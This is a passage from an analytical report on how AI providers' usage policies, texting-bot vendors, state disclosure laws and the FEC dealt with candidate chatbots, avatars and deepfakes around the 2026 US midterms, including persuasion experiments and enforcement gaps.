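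Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noticed that OpenAI's election statement prohibits "scaled" messaging, while its formal policy bans campaigning without that qualification. OpenAI's help article adopts the narrower ban. Most campaign cases depend on the article's definition, but a campaign can't check what that definition was a month earlier, because the article shows only how recently OpenAI updated it. The usage policies, by contrast, have a public changelog going back to 2021.

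### Imitation, exceptions and appeals at OpenAI

Two other clauses in OpenAI's policies deal with imitation. One bans "impersonation" without qualification, in a list with deceit, fraud, scams and spam. The other bans using a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A use violates this second clause only if it both lacks consent and could confuse authenticity. A voice clone that the candidate approved would not violate it, and neither would an obvious cartoon made without the candidate's consent.

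OpenAI's January 2024 rules left open whether a label is enough, and the likeness clause partly settles this. For a cloned face or voice, an unmissable label is probably enough. It is less certain whether a text-only bot uses a "likeness" at all, since the policy's examples are a photorealistic image and a voice.

These clauses matter most for avatars that have no campaign behind them. A bot like DonBot, which a challenger used against the incumbent, would break the campaigning rule however it was labeled. A comedian's bot of a senator who is not up for election would have to follow only the rules on impersonation and likeness. Satire of a candidate in mid-campaign is harder to classify, because OpenAI counts implied advocacy as campaigning and its policies have no express exception for parody. A single fake video of an opponent is also a borderline case because it is not clearly "scaled",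 but the likeness clause would cover it if viewers could mistake it for real footage, and the help article separately prohibits "deceptive synthetic media".

OpenAI also builds safeguards for images into its products, though these don't affect chatbots that communicate in text. On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI said in an update that ChatGPT now answers requests for images of election interference with cartoon-like illustrations instead of photorealistic ones. The company also marks its images with SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, and with C2PA metadata, a signed record of where a file came from. It offers a public tool that checks for both, though Bernard points out that, according to the tool's own FAQ, people can strip these signals out.

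OpenAI may allow "specific partners" to do things its policies otherwise prohibit, after considering who they are, what they propose to do, what safeguards apply and what they promise about compliance. The only example in the policies is work for national security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but OpenAI does not limit exceptions to such work. In principle, it could approve one candidate's bot and refuse a rival's, and the policies do not commit it to publishing either decision. There is no known exception for a campaign.

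A developer who loses access can appeal, and OpenAI promises to "work to make things right" if it has made a mistake. The policies set no deadline for a decision and mention no outside reviewer. Without a deadline, even a successful appeal could come too late for a campaign. OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot four days before the New Hampshire primary. OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", so a developer could lose its account even after showing that it had not broken the campaigning rule.

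One of the November changes requires companies to get OpenAI's approval before giving others direct access to its models. The change is relevant to the route Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign took in 2024, when its chatbot used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Building a product on the models does not by itself require approval, so the maker of a customer-service chatbot would not need it. The clause does not specify whether an approved reseller must pass the campaigning ban on to its own customers.

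### Anthropic's change of approach

In *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024), Anthropic said it did not let candidates use its model, Claude, to build chatbots that could "pretend to be them", or let anyone use Claude for targeted political campaigns. It explained that generative AI was relatively new and that the company was taking "a cautious approach".

Anthropic made the ban explicit in a May 2024 revision. That October, its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) summarized the rules as barring users from having Claude promote a particular candidate, party or issue, or solicit votes or financial contributions. In a review after the election, Anthropic added that the revision had extended its policies to voter targeting and impersonation. A candidate's bot would have had trouble complying with any of these rules, since its purpose is to promote the candidate.

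Anthropic dropped the blanket ban the following year. *Usage policy update* (2025), published in August, reported complaints from users that the ban had also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September, the company would prohibit uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved "voter and campaign targeting". Anthropic still described the effect of AI-generated campaign content on democracy as a prominent risk, but had concluded that a blanket ban was the wrong way to deal with it.

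That version governed the midterms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November, nine days after the vote. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced it in October, said that most of the changes clarified existing rules and that the company was "refocusing" the elections section. At least one change did more than clarify. Rijo (2026) compared the two texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* and found that the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" had been removed.

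This matters more for bots that contact voters than for those that only respond to visitors on a website. During the midterms, a Claude-based texting bot that chose its arguments from a voter's profile would have broken Anthropic's rules. Since 12 November it would not, provided it deceived nobody and collected the data lawfully. Anthropic also removed the 2025 ban on "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity", a phrase so vague that a cautious campaign lawyer might have applied it to any candidate bot. OpenAI still forbids using its models to work out which voter should get which message.

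### Whether Claude may speak for a candidate

Three parts of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bear on an authorized, labeled candidate bot, and none of them forbids it.

The first rule is that nothing a user makes or runs with Claude may "falsely appear to come from" a real candidate or that candidate's campaign. A bot that the candidate ordered does come from the candidate, so the appearance isn't false. The same clause covers synthetic media "not disclosed as synthetic", so labeled media complies with that part. The second rule prohibits automated calls or messages to voters at scale if they conceal their artificial origin. The third requires all chatbots that deal directly with the public, political or not, to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface, but they don't have to mention Claude.

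Other Anthropic statements also suggest that an authorized, labeled candidate bot is allowed. The company now notes that its rules do not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, lists "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests in a 600-prompt test of Anthropic's models. The permission is inferred from the policy, though, because Anthropic is not known to have said outright that candidates may now build chatbots of themselves.

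An authorized bot can still break the rules by making factual errors. Anthropic prohibits generating false or misleading information about candidates, policies and voting procedures, even without intent to deceive. Kennedy's 2024 chatbot, which sent some voters to the wrong state's registration page, would have violated this clause. Under a literal reading, nearly every candidate bot would eventually violate it, since language models make mistakes. Anthropic presumably means to act only on serious or repeated errors, but the policy sets no threshold.

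The rules are less clear about a bot that the candidate has not approved. Anthropic's ban on impersonating real people exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which would protect an openly satirical avatar. DonBot was neither parody nor fiction, because its maker wanted it to give the incumbent's real positions. It was labeled, so it didn't falsely appear to come from him. But the elections clause also lists "fabricated statements" among the things it prohibits, and a language model answering new questions in a politician's name composes statements the politician never made. Anthropic could reasonably decide such a case either way.

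Anthropic would also have trouble telling authorized bots from unauthorized ones. Instructions telling Claude to answer as a particular candidate look much the same whether they come from the candidate's staff or from a prankster, and Anthropic may have no way to check for consent without asking. OpenAI avoids this problem by banning both. Its rule is cruder, but a reviewer can apply it after a few minutes with the bot.

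Claude produces no images, audio or video, so Anthropic's rules govern what an avatar says and leave its face and voice to other companies.

### The other providers

Most other large providers have published less. Bernard compared the companies in June 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had issued statements specifically about their AI models in that year's elections, though Google had updated its elections page.

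Google's page covers deceptive advertising, search and YouTube, including a tool that helps politicians find videos using their likeness. According to Bernard, the page does not discuss rules or safeguards against making deceptive election content with Google's chatbot, Gemini, or its image and video generators. Google adds a SynthID watermark to the output of its generative products, and Gemini can recognize the watermark in files that users upload, which helps people identify a fake after someone has made it.

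Meta's election statement has the same gap. It deals with labels on AI-generated advertising and with influence campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, but Bernard found nothing in it on safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot or for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Llama's terms ban creating or promoting disinformation, which would cover a deceptive avatar but probably not an honest one. A group of US lawmakers called Meta's approach to the 2026 elections "inadequate" in a letter that Capitol Releases reproduces. They complained that Meta had recently launched a tool for making deepfakes of its users without their consent, then had to withdraw it.

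Microsoft made several election commitments before the previous cycle, especially on political deepfakes, but had not updated them for 2026 when Bernard wrote. Elon Musk's xAI had no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that the company's chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Where a company has no election rule, its general terms on fraud or impersonation may still prohibit some avatars, but a campaign that wants to clone its own candidate faces little restriction.

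Some smaller companies are stricter. Perplexity, an AI search company, prohibits using its product for political campaigns. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, and the French model developer Mistral both have specific rules and some safeguards for elections. The image generator Midjourney tells users not to make images "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election", according to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms. That rule would bar an official portrait for a candidate's avatar as well as a fake picture of an opponent.

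The table shows how the rules apply to an avatar. A dash means that the comparisons by Bernard and ConductAtlas do not settle the question.

| Provider | Campaigning | Authorized, labeled bot | Unauthorized imitation | Labeling | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No scaled messaging for or against a candidate | No | No, if it campaigns or people could take it for the real person | No deception about AI origin; watermarks on images | Yes, to OpenAI |
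| Anthropic | Yes, unless deceptive | Apparently yes | No, if it falsely appears to come from the candidate; disclosed parody is allowed | Public chatbots must disclose that they are AI | None described in the usage policy |
| Perplexity | No | No, if it campaigns | No, if it campaigns | – | – |
| Midjourney | No campaign images | No images for it | No images for it, if it is meant to influence an election | – | – |
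| ElevenLabs | Has election rules | – | – | – | – |
| Google | No rule for its AI models on its elections page | – | – | Watermarks on AI output | – |
| Meta | No rule for its AI models in its election statement | – | Llama's terms ban disinformation | Labels on AI-made ads | – |
| Microsoft | No update for 2026 | No violation found in Kennedy's 2024 bot | – | Promised work on C2PA before the 2024 cycle | – |
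| xAI | No clear election rule | – | – | – | – |

A campaign that wants an official chatbot can therefore choose among several providers. The differences between their rules matter most to campaigns that OpenAI has turned away.

### The 2024 accord and Senator Warner's letters

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, a group of AI companies tried to set common expectations by signing the voluntary Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. The accord covered deceptive content rather than campaigning in general, so it did not settle whether a candidate could have a non-deceptive chatbot.

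By May 2024, Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was asking the companies what they had done about the accord. His press release, reprinted as Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024), described it as a "high-level roadmap" and called for concrete measures before the November election.

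Warner tried again on 16 March 2026, writing to social media companies, AI developers and makers of editing software to urge measures on transparency, collaboration and enforcement, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). MeriTalk reported that he conceded Russian media manipulation had made no noticeable difference to the 2024 results but argued that generative AI had improved greatly since then. He was particularly concerned about impersonation and misinformation.

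In his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Warner (2026) called voluntary efforts such as the accord "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation". He also counted them and a patchwork of state laws among the only meaningful measures in place. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* summarized his message as a warning that voluntary promises were no longer enough, although by letter he could only ask for more of them.

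Anthropic published its election statement less than six weeks after Warner's letters, and OpenAI had published its own by June. Both companies had made similar statements in 2024, so they might well have done so again without the letters. Microsoft's silence is clearer evidence of what happened to the accord's promises, which covered only one election year and which no company was obliged to renew.

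OpenAI supports the current version of the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act and a bill that would have a federal agency report on AI risks and voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observes that neither bill appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce deceptive media.

### How the companies enforce their rules

According to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies, until October 2022 developers needed the company's approval before releasing an application to the public, and in November 2022 it stopped requiring them to register their applications. OpenAI has since relied on automated and manual monitoring. A candidate bot can therefore go live without OpenAI's knowledge, which helps explain why reporters found several of the 2024 bots at about the same time as the company did, or sooner.

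For 2026, OpenAI said that its detection had improved since 2024 and that it would restrict or terminate access for users who tried to interfere with elections. Since February 2024, it has regularly published reports on the misuse it finds, including covert influence operations. But a labeled campaign bot with a candidate's name on it is not covert, and the election statement gives no count of accounts closed for campaigning. Outsiders can't tell from the statement how often OpenAI enforces its ban on such bots, or whether it does so only when someone complains.

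Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag likely violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. In 2024 it said that it normally began with a warning, suspended access only in extreme cases and had people review those decisions carefully. Rijo found that the previous policy let Anthropic restrict or end a customer's access if it learned of a violation, whereas the current one requires only that it "suspect" one. The new policy also adds warnings and limits on use as milder penalties. It covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, so a campaign could not avoid Anthropic's rules by going through one of them, as Kennedy's campaign could avoid OpenAI's rules under Microsoft's terms.

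For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that violated its election rules. If the second figure is a share of the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, too few to show much about what kinds of violation occur. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had remained rare, even though more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting.

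These usage figures cover Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. A campaign would normally build a candidate bot through the API, so the figures would not include it even if it talked to thousands of voters.

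## Chatbots that text and talk as candidates in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 midterms, several companies sold campaigns chatbots that text with voters, in some cases as the candidate. OpenAI bans public-facing campaign chatbots, so any of these bots that ran on its models broke its rules, but the sellers do not advertise which models they use.

### The texting firms and their customers

Political texting expanded in 2020, when candidates were struggling to reach voters in other ways, but someone had to read and answer the replies. A language model can answer thousands of people at once. Tom Carroll, chief executive of Convos, told NPR in July 2026 that his company's bot replies within 30 seconds in any language.

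Convos worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had signed up about half that number. Vector Political, another texting firm, had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. Akillion, which says many of its clients are running for office, launched a product for candidates called IONCandidate in June. It partnered with Subtext, which also runs texting services for newsrooms, musicians and sports teams.

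These figures come from the companies themselves, and NPR found it hard to find out how many campaigns were using such bots. Few clients want publicity. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, said some candidates are protecting their "secret sauce" and that nobody knows yet how the public will feel about the tool.

The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia against the Republican Riley Moore, used chatbots to text voters. Watson (2026), in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, reported for CBS News that Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centers that local people do not want. He said that using the chatbots was probably his campaign's most complicated decision, but he hoped they would help people feel that the campaign was listening to them.

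Parsi was also unusual for a Democrat. People in the business told NPR that Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats, and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns that poll simulated voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, thinks Democrats hold back because of AI's environmental footprint and its effect on labor unions.

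The best-documented texting program of the year supported Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in Wisconsin's April Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned committee, hired Convos to promote Taylor, a former Democratic legislator. The committee told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided received texts and that over 10,000 responded. Taylor won by a large margin, so the texts are unlikely to have decided the race.

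| Program | Texts | Response | Response per 100 texts or recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convos for Defend Our Courts | More than 1.1 million recipients | Over 10,000 people | About 0.9 |
| Vector Political, January to July 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| IONCandidate, for one campaign | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,400 replies | 2 |

Akillion and Subtext advertise a peak response rate of 4.77% and call it nearly five times the industry standard, which implies a standard of about 1%. By that measure, the Wisconsin texts got an ordinary response. This is unsurprising, because most people decide whether to answer a text before they have any experience of the bot, which can only affect what happens after they reply.

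Santalucia's own estimate is higher. He told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. His two sets of figures can both be right if Vector Political texts each person several times and does not count a reply such as "stop" as a conversation. He said a few people talk to the bot for hours.

Companies also sell the bots for fundraising. In the campaign that Subtext describes, the 71,000 texts brought in 115 contributions, or one for roughly every 620 texts. Subtext does not give the size of the contributions or compare the bot's texts with texts that volunteers answered, so the figures can't show how much the bot added to the campaign's fundraising.

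### A conversation from the first text to the voter file

A campaign or its vendor first supplies the information the bot will use. For Taylor, Convos used her voting history and policy positions, and added election details that voters asked for, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Those details can be riskier than the policy positions, because a wrong answer about where or when to vote can keep someone from voting.

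Accounts differ on whether a human or the AI sends the first message. Wilson told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends it, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Campaigns & Elections reports that at Convos the AI agent sends the "starter texts". Convos advises campaigns to keep that text short, with one sentence, an introduction and a question.

The bot speaks either as an assistant or as the candidate. The Wisconsin bot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant" and referred to Taylor in the third person, so it was a campaign chatbot but not a candidate avatar. IONCandidate is an avatar, which Subtext describes as a "candidate persona" that answers voters "in the candidate's voice", by which it means the candidate's writing style.

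In its announcement, Subtext also explains how the product could save super PACs money. A super PAC that bought it could not ask for the candidate's approval without raising the question of illegal coordination, the same problem the makers of Dean.Bot faced. Defend Our Courts avoided this problem by using a bot that did not claim to be Taylor.

The campaign should disclose the AI next, at the latest. Andrew Missey, a co-founder of Convos, gave Campaigns & Elections a commercial reason to mention it in the first text. He said some people are more willing to reply and have longer conversations when they know they are texting an AI. His evidence is anecdotal, but if he is right, a campaign loses little by disclosing. Subtext's announcement does not mention disclosure.

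The software collects data from its conversations with voters. Convos tags every reply by sentiment, topic and level of support for the candidate, according to MFStrategies' *The Impact*, a newsletter promoting the product under its former name, PubSent. Campaigns receive reports on the most common questions and frustrations. IONCandidate goes further by adding each exchange to the person's voter file, the record that campaigns keep on every registered voter. It then groups voters by what they have said and uses the groups to target later messages.

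Volunteers who knock on doors also record who supports the candidate, but a volunteer might write only "undecided, worried about schools", while the bot keeps every word. A voter who believes she is asking the candidate a question in private may not realize that the bot is also recording her views under her name.

Campaign staff may step in near the end of a conversation. IONCandidate passes "sensitive or complex conversations" to a staff member, and Convos flags people who need a personal follow-up. The software selects these cases. Subtext also promises that the product needs no "manual oversight", which suggests that in most conversations nobody on the campaign reads an answer before the voter does. Convos says its system will recognize from context a voter's request to be left alone, even without the word "stop".

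In Georgia, by contrast, voters have to go to Clark Dean's campaign website to use his bot, the Dean Machine. According to Clark Dean for Governor, it answers in several languages and requires no login or personal information. The campaign can therefore learn what visitors ask without necessarily knowing who they are, while a texting firm starts with a phone number it can match to a name.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that many campaigns in the state used AI behind the scenes, but only Dean had given voters a chatbot of himself, the Dean Machine. The newspaper warned that one bad answer on a subject such as abortion could spread widely. A texting bot could also give a bad answer, but people are less likely to notice because each voter sees only one conversation.

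### Which models the bots use

The companies' published descriptions of these products do not name a model provider. Akillion's platform lets customers run their own language models or bots, so it may use open-weight models, but it may also build on a commercial one. In its announcement, the Dean campaign said only that the bot was "trained on" Dean's positions. NPR, KSL and Campaigns & Elections report no action by a provider against these firms.

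The makers of Ashley, an earlier phone bot that called Pennsylvania voters for Shamaine Daniels, said they had combined more than 20 AI models, some open-source and some proprietary. They would not say whether any came from OpenAI or another company that restricts campaign use, iNFOnews reported.

A voter cannot tell from the messages which model a chatbot runs on. Texts are plain characters, without the kind of hidden watermark that OpenAI and Google add to images. The voter could ask the bot, but the firm can instruct it not to answer, and language models sometimes misidentify themselves. A firm that uses several models can also switch between them during a conversation.

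The provider is in a better position because the firm's instructions and the voter's questions pass through its computers. Software should be able to spot messages full of candidates' names and polling dates without much difficulty. It might still be hard to tell a banned bot from a permitted use, such as a newsroom's election guide, when both run through the account of a company that serves many kinds of customers.

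OpenAI's ban is almost impossible to evaluate from outside because the texting firms don't disclose which models they use. The public record would look the same whether the ban was working because every firm avoided OpenAI's models, or failing because some firms used them without OpenAI noticing. In 2024, reporters could often establish which model a bot used because its maker or a vendor's website disclosed it. The texting firms have good reason to be more discreet, since they could lose a hundred clients' bots at once if OpenAI suspended them.

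What a firm must disclose to voters also depends on which AI provider it uses. Anthropic requires bots built on Claude to disclose that they are AI, so a firm using Claude could not let its clients decide whether to disclose this, as Convos does. A firm whose provider has no such rule would only have to follow the law.

### Laws on undisclosed bots

Rules on political advertising are mostly written for fixed messages that everyone can see, but a chatbot writes a different message for each voter. *Closing the Regulatory Gap*, a Mila policy brief by Lin, Curtis and colleagues, treats this kind of persuasion as a gap in those rules. State deepfake laws do little to fill it.

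California was the first state to pass a law on bots that try to influence votes. The law took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with people in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and influence their vote. The same rule covers bots that sell things. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

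As enacted, the law has two weaknesses when applied to campaign texts. The state must prove intent to deceive, and a campaign whose bot gives accurate answers in the candidate's name could argue that it deceived nobody about the content. The law also defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A chatbot like the Dean Machine clearly fits that definition, but an ordinary text message may not.

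NPR describes the California rule more strictly, as requiring disclosure of the bot in the first message, but the 2019 law does not mention a first message. Still, a campaign can protect itself from liability under this law with just one clear sentence disclosing the bot at the start.

New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters information about an election. That rule would be easier to enforce because the state would not have to show what the campaign intended. Chatbot laws passed in Utah in 2024 and Maine in 2025 require businesses to disclose AI in certain dealings with consumers, but a campaign asking for a vote is probably not doing business in that sense. Georgia's legislators sent Governor Brian Kemp a bill on chatbot disclosure and child safety in 2026.

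Even a good disclosure rule may not give voters the information they most want. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR that she had no idea who was on the other side. Disclosing that a text came from an AI would not have identified who was behind it.

Texts about Israel show why the sender's identity matters. WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026) reports that millions of Americans received AI-written texts from a group called Friends for Peace, in a campaign that Israel's government paid for. In one exchange that Responsible Statecraft published, a texter called John claimed that much of the online content about Gaza was fake and sent a link to a video. Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's campaign, owns the firm behind the video.

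These texts made arguments about Israel and did not pose as a candidate. But Noah Kai Newkirk, a Democrat running for Congress in Arizona, complained to the state's attorney general that they interfered in his primary, where policy on Israel was a major issue, according to Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG*. His case would be difficult under a law like California's, because it would require proof that the texts were meant to influence a vote in an election.

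### Consent to campaign texts

Federal law gives voters little control over whether a texting bot contacts them. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids anyone to call a mobile phone with an autodialer, or with an artificial or recorded voice, unless the recipient has agreed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, treats texts as calls. But in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that equipment counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns text the numbers in their voter files, so most of their software does not count as an autodialer. The national Do Not Call registry covers only sales calls.

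Before that ruling, texting firms had a strong reason to make a person press "send" on every message, because it helped them argue that they were not using an autodialer. The habit may partly explain why a human still sends the first text in most AI programs. The ruling also made it less legally risky to give that job to a bot, as Convos reportedly does, than it would have been in 2020.

The law is stricter about bots that call voters than about bots that text them. The FCC ruled in 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a campaign needs a voter's consent before a bot calls their mobile phone in a candidate's cloned voice. The campaign can usually send the same words by text in the candidate's name without asking first.

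Phone carriers fill some of the gap with their own rules. They require campaigns to register before sending bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers, and they can block senders who ignore the rules. Their industry guidelines also call for the recipient's consent. Here too, private companies restrict political messages that the law allows, but the carriers' rules cover unwanted texts in general, not AI or imitations of candidates specifically.

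### How far a conversation shifts a voter

OpenAI first banned campaign chatbots partly because it did not know how persuasive they could be. David Rand and colleagues have since measured this in experiments, summarized by Nature Asia, in which people talked to an AI model that argued for one of the candidates in a national election. The researchers instructed the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and to acknowledge the other person's views.

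The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who first stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates. People who already agreed with their chatbot became slightly firmer in their views, and people who disagreed shifted more. On a 100-point scale, the Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while the Trump bot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him.

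The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections, and opposed voters moved by about 10 points. American voters may have been harder to shift because they already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. If so, bots could have more effect in contests where voters know little about the candidates, such as state legislative primaries or judicial elections like Wisconsin's.

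These are large effects for political persuasion. The American shift toward Harris was roughly four times what earlier researchers had measured for video advertisements in presidential races. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* suggests that chatbots could replace door knocks and phone banks in persuasive campaigning.

MFStrategies' newsletter also cites a shift of 25 points for "optimized" models. That number comes from separate experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which researchers tuned models to persuade. The conversations were about political issues, and people probably change their minds more easily about a policy they have rarely considered than about a candidate they plan to vote for, so the figure is not a good guide to what a campaign's texting bot would achieve.

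AEI, a think tank in Washington, explains that the most effective way for the models in the British experiments to persuade people was to pack an argument with factual claims, and that this worked whether or not the claims were true. Campaign texts usually try to provoke fear or anger, so a calm bot with a long list of factual claims would be a change of style. It could also be more misleading, since the most persuasive models in these experiments tended to be less accurate. A firm that adjusts its bot to win over as many voters as possible might make it less truthful without intending to.

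The experiments differ importantly from a real campaign because the researchers recruited people to have the conversation, while a campaign must first persuade voters to reply. In Wisconsin, about 1 in 110 people who received the text replied. If the Wisconsin bot had won over 1 in 11 of the 10,000 people who replied, as the pro-Carney bot did in the Canadian experiment, it would have gained about 900 votes, or fewer than 1 for every 1,000 people who received the text.

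That estimate is probably too high, because some replies must have been complaints or requests to stop, and some must have come from people who already supported Taylor. Nine hundred votes could still decide a close race for the legislature, but would rarely decide a statewide one, at least while voters answer so few texts. Jessica Alter, whose group Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that texting worked until campaigns overused it, and she doubted that AI was best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

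The case for a ban on persuasive bots therefore depends heavily on how many voters will talk to them. The firms could help settle this. If a campaign texted a random half of its list and later surveyed both halves, it would learn how many votes the bot had changed, including among people who never replied.

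## The FEC's 2024 decision and the Biden robocall case

Federal election law has one provision aimed at people who speak in a candidate's name without permission. Section 30124 of title 52 of the US Code prohibits "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", and the FEC enforces it. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to write a rule applying the section to deepfakes. The FEC declined in September 2024, and throughout the 2026 campaign it had too few members to enforce the section.

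### What section 30124 prohibits

The section contains two bans. Subsection (a), the impersonation ban, applies only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. They may not fraudulently present themselves, or a group they control, as speaking or acting for another candidate or a party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Subsection (b), the fundraising ban, prohibits anyone from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions.

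The Institute for Free Speech (2024), a nonprofit that opposes restrictions on political speech, gives an example of how each ban can be broken. Smith's campaign breaks the impersonation ban if it tries to hurt Jones by running an ad presented as coming from Jones's campaign. A "scam PAC" breaks the fundraising ban if it claims to act for Smith while raising money for its own operators.

"Damaging" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Since 2002 the FEC has taken it to mean that the message's maker intended to suppress votes for the misrepresented candidate or party. *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (FEC, 2024) repeats this definition.

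The FEC's past cases mostly depended on who appeared to have sent the message. Sean Cooksey, a Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024 and opposed Public Citizen's request, describes several of them in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*. In 2000, the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican running for Congress in California, mailed a letter criticizing her Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. Only very small print on the back flap of the envelope indicated the real sender. The FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. But in 1993 it found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source.

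The FEC has successfully enforced the fundraising ban in court at least once. In 2010, a federal judge in Texas ruled for the FEC in a case about the Republican Victory Committee, whose founder had raised nearly $50,000 by presenting the group as an official representative of the Republican Party.

None of these cases involved a realistic recording of a candidate. A deepfake can disclose who paid for it and still convince viewers that the candidate said the words. Under the FEC's precedents, this is different from fraud about the source.

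### Public Citizen's two petitions

Public Citizen petitioned the FEC twice in 2023. Its president, Robert Weissman, and its lobbyist Craig Holman made the first request in *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against 'Fraudulent Misrepresentation'*. They argued that a candidate who releases a deepfake of an opponent is misrepresenting himself as speaking for that opponent. They distinguished deepfakes, which make viewers believe the opponent really did what is shown, from videos that imagine how an opponent might behave. They worried most about a convincing fake spreading just before an election, when voters would have no way to check it.

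On 22 June 2023 the commissioners deadlocked over whether to seek public comment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). Public Citizen reported a 3–3 vote and called the outcome "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency".

Public Citizen filed again on 13 July, this time asking for a rule that exempted any deepfake with a clear and conspicuous notice that AI had generated it and that the events were not real. It also accepted that parody is not fraud. On 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments, although some still doubted they had the authority to make such a rule. They received more than 2,000 comments, including a joint one from 52 members of Congress who supported the request.

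The petition gave two examples. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had posted fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. In Chicago, a Twitter account posing as a news outlet had posted a recording that used a clone of mayoral candidate Paul Vallas's voice to make him seem to condone police brutality. Only the DeSantis images could have been a test case for the impersonation ban, because mayor is not a federal office.

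Even if the FEC had agreed to everything Public Citizen asked for, the rule would not have covered super PACs, nonprofits or ordinary citizens, because the impersonation ban applies only to candidates and the people who work for them. Public Citizen conceded this in its comment but thought a limited rule was still worth having because a federal candidate's campaign had already distributed a deepfake.

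### The dispute over the FEC's authority

Much of the legal argument was about the word "himself". The impersonation ban prohibits a candidate from misrepresenting himself as speaking for someone else. Public Citizen argued that a candidate who puts invented words in another candidate's cloned voice breaks this rule, because listeners believe they are hearing the other candidate. The Republican National Committee replied that the ban covers impersonation, not deception in general. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, the committee's view was that the DeSantis campaign could post the Fauci images as long as it did not pose as Trump or claim to act for his campaign.

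The Institute for Free Speech argued that Public Citizen was describing defamation, which is a matter for the courts. Candidates who object to a false ad normally send a warning letter to the sponsor and the stations, and determined ones sue. The institute did not claim that a defamatory deepfake is protected speech, and it thought people who knowingly fake a candidate's words could be liable even under the demanding standard for defaming a public figure. But a defamation judgment usually comes long after election day.

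It also argued that "damaging" would be hopelessly subjective if the FEC applied it to messages that did not misrepresent who was speaking. One of its examples was Dean.Bot, the super PAC's imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. It questioned how the FEC would decide whether the bot was damaging if the bot misstated Phillips's positions, or if his campaign merely thought the bot was doing harm. Dean.Bot is a poor test of the petition, however, because Public Citizen had conceded that the rule could not cover outside groups.

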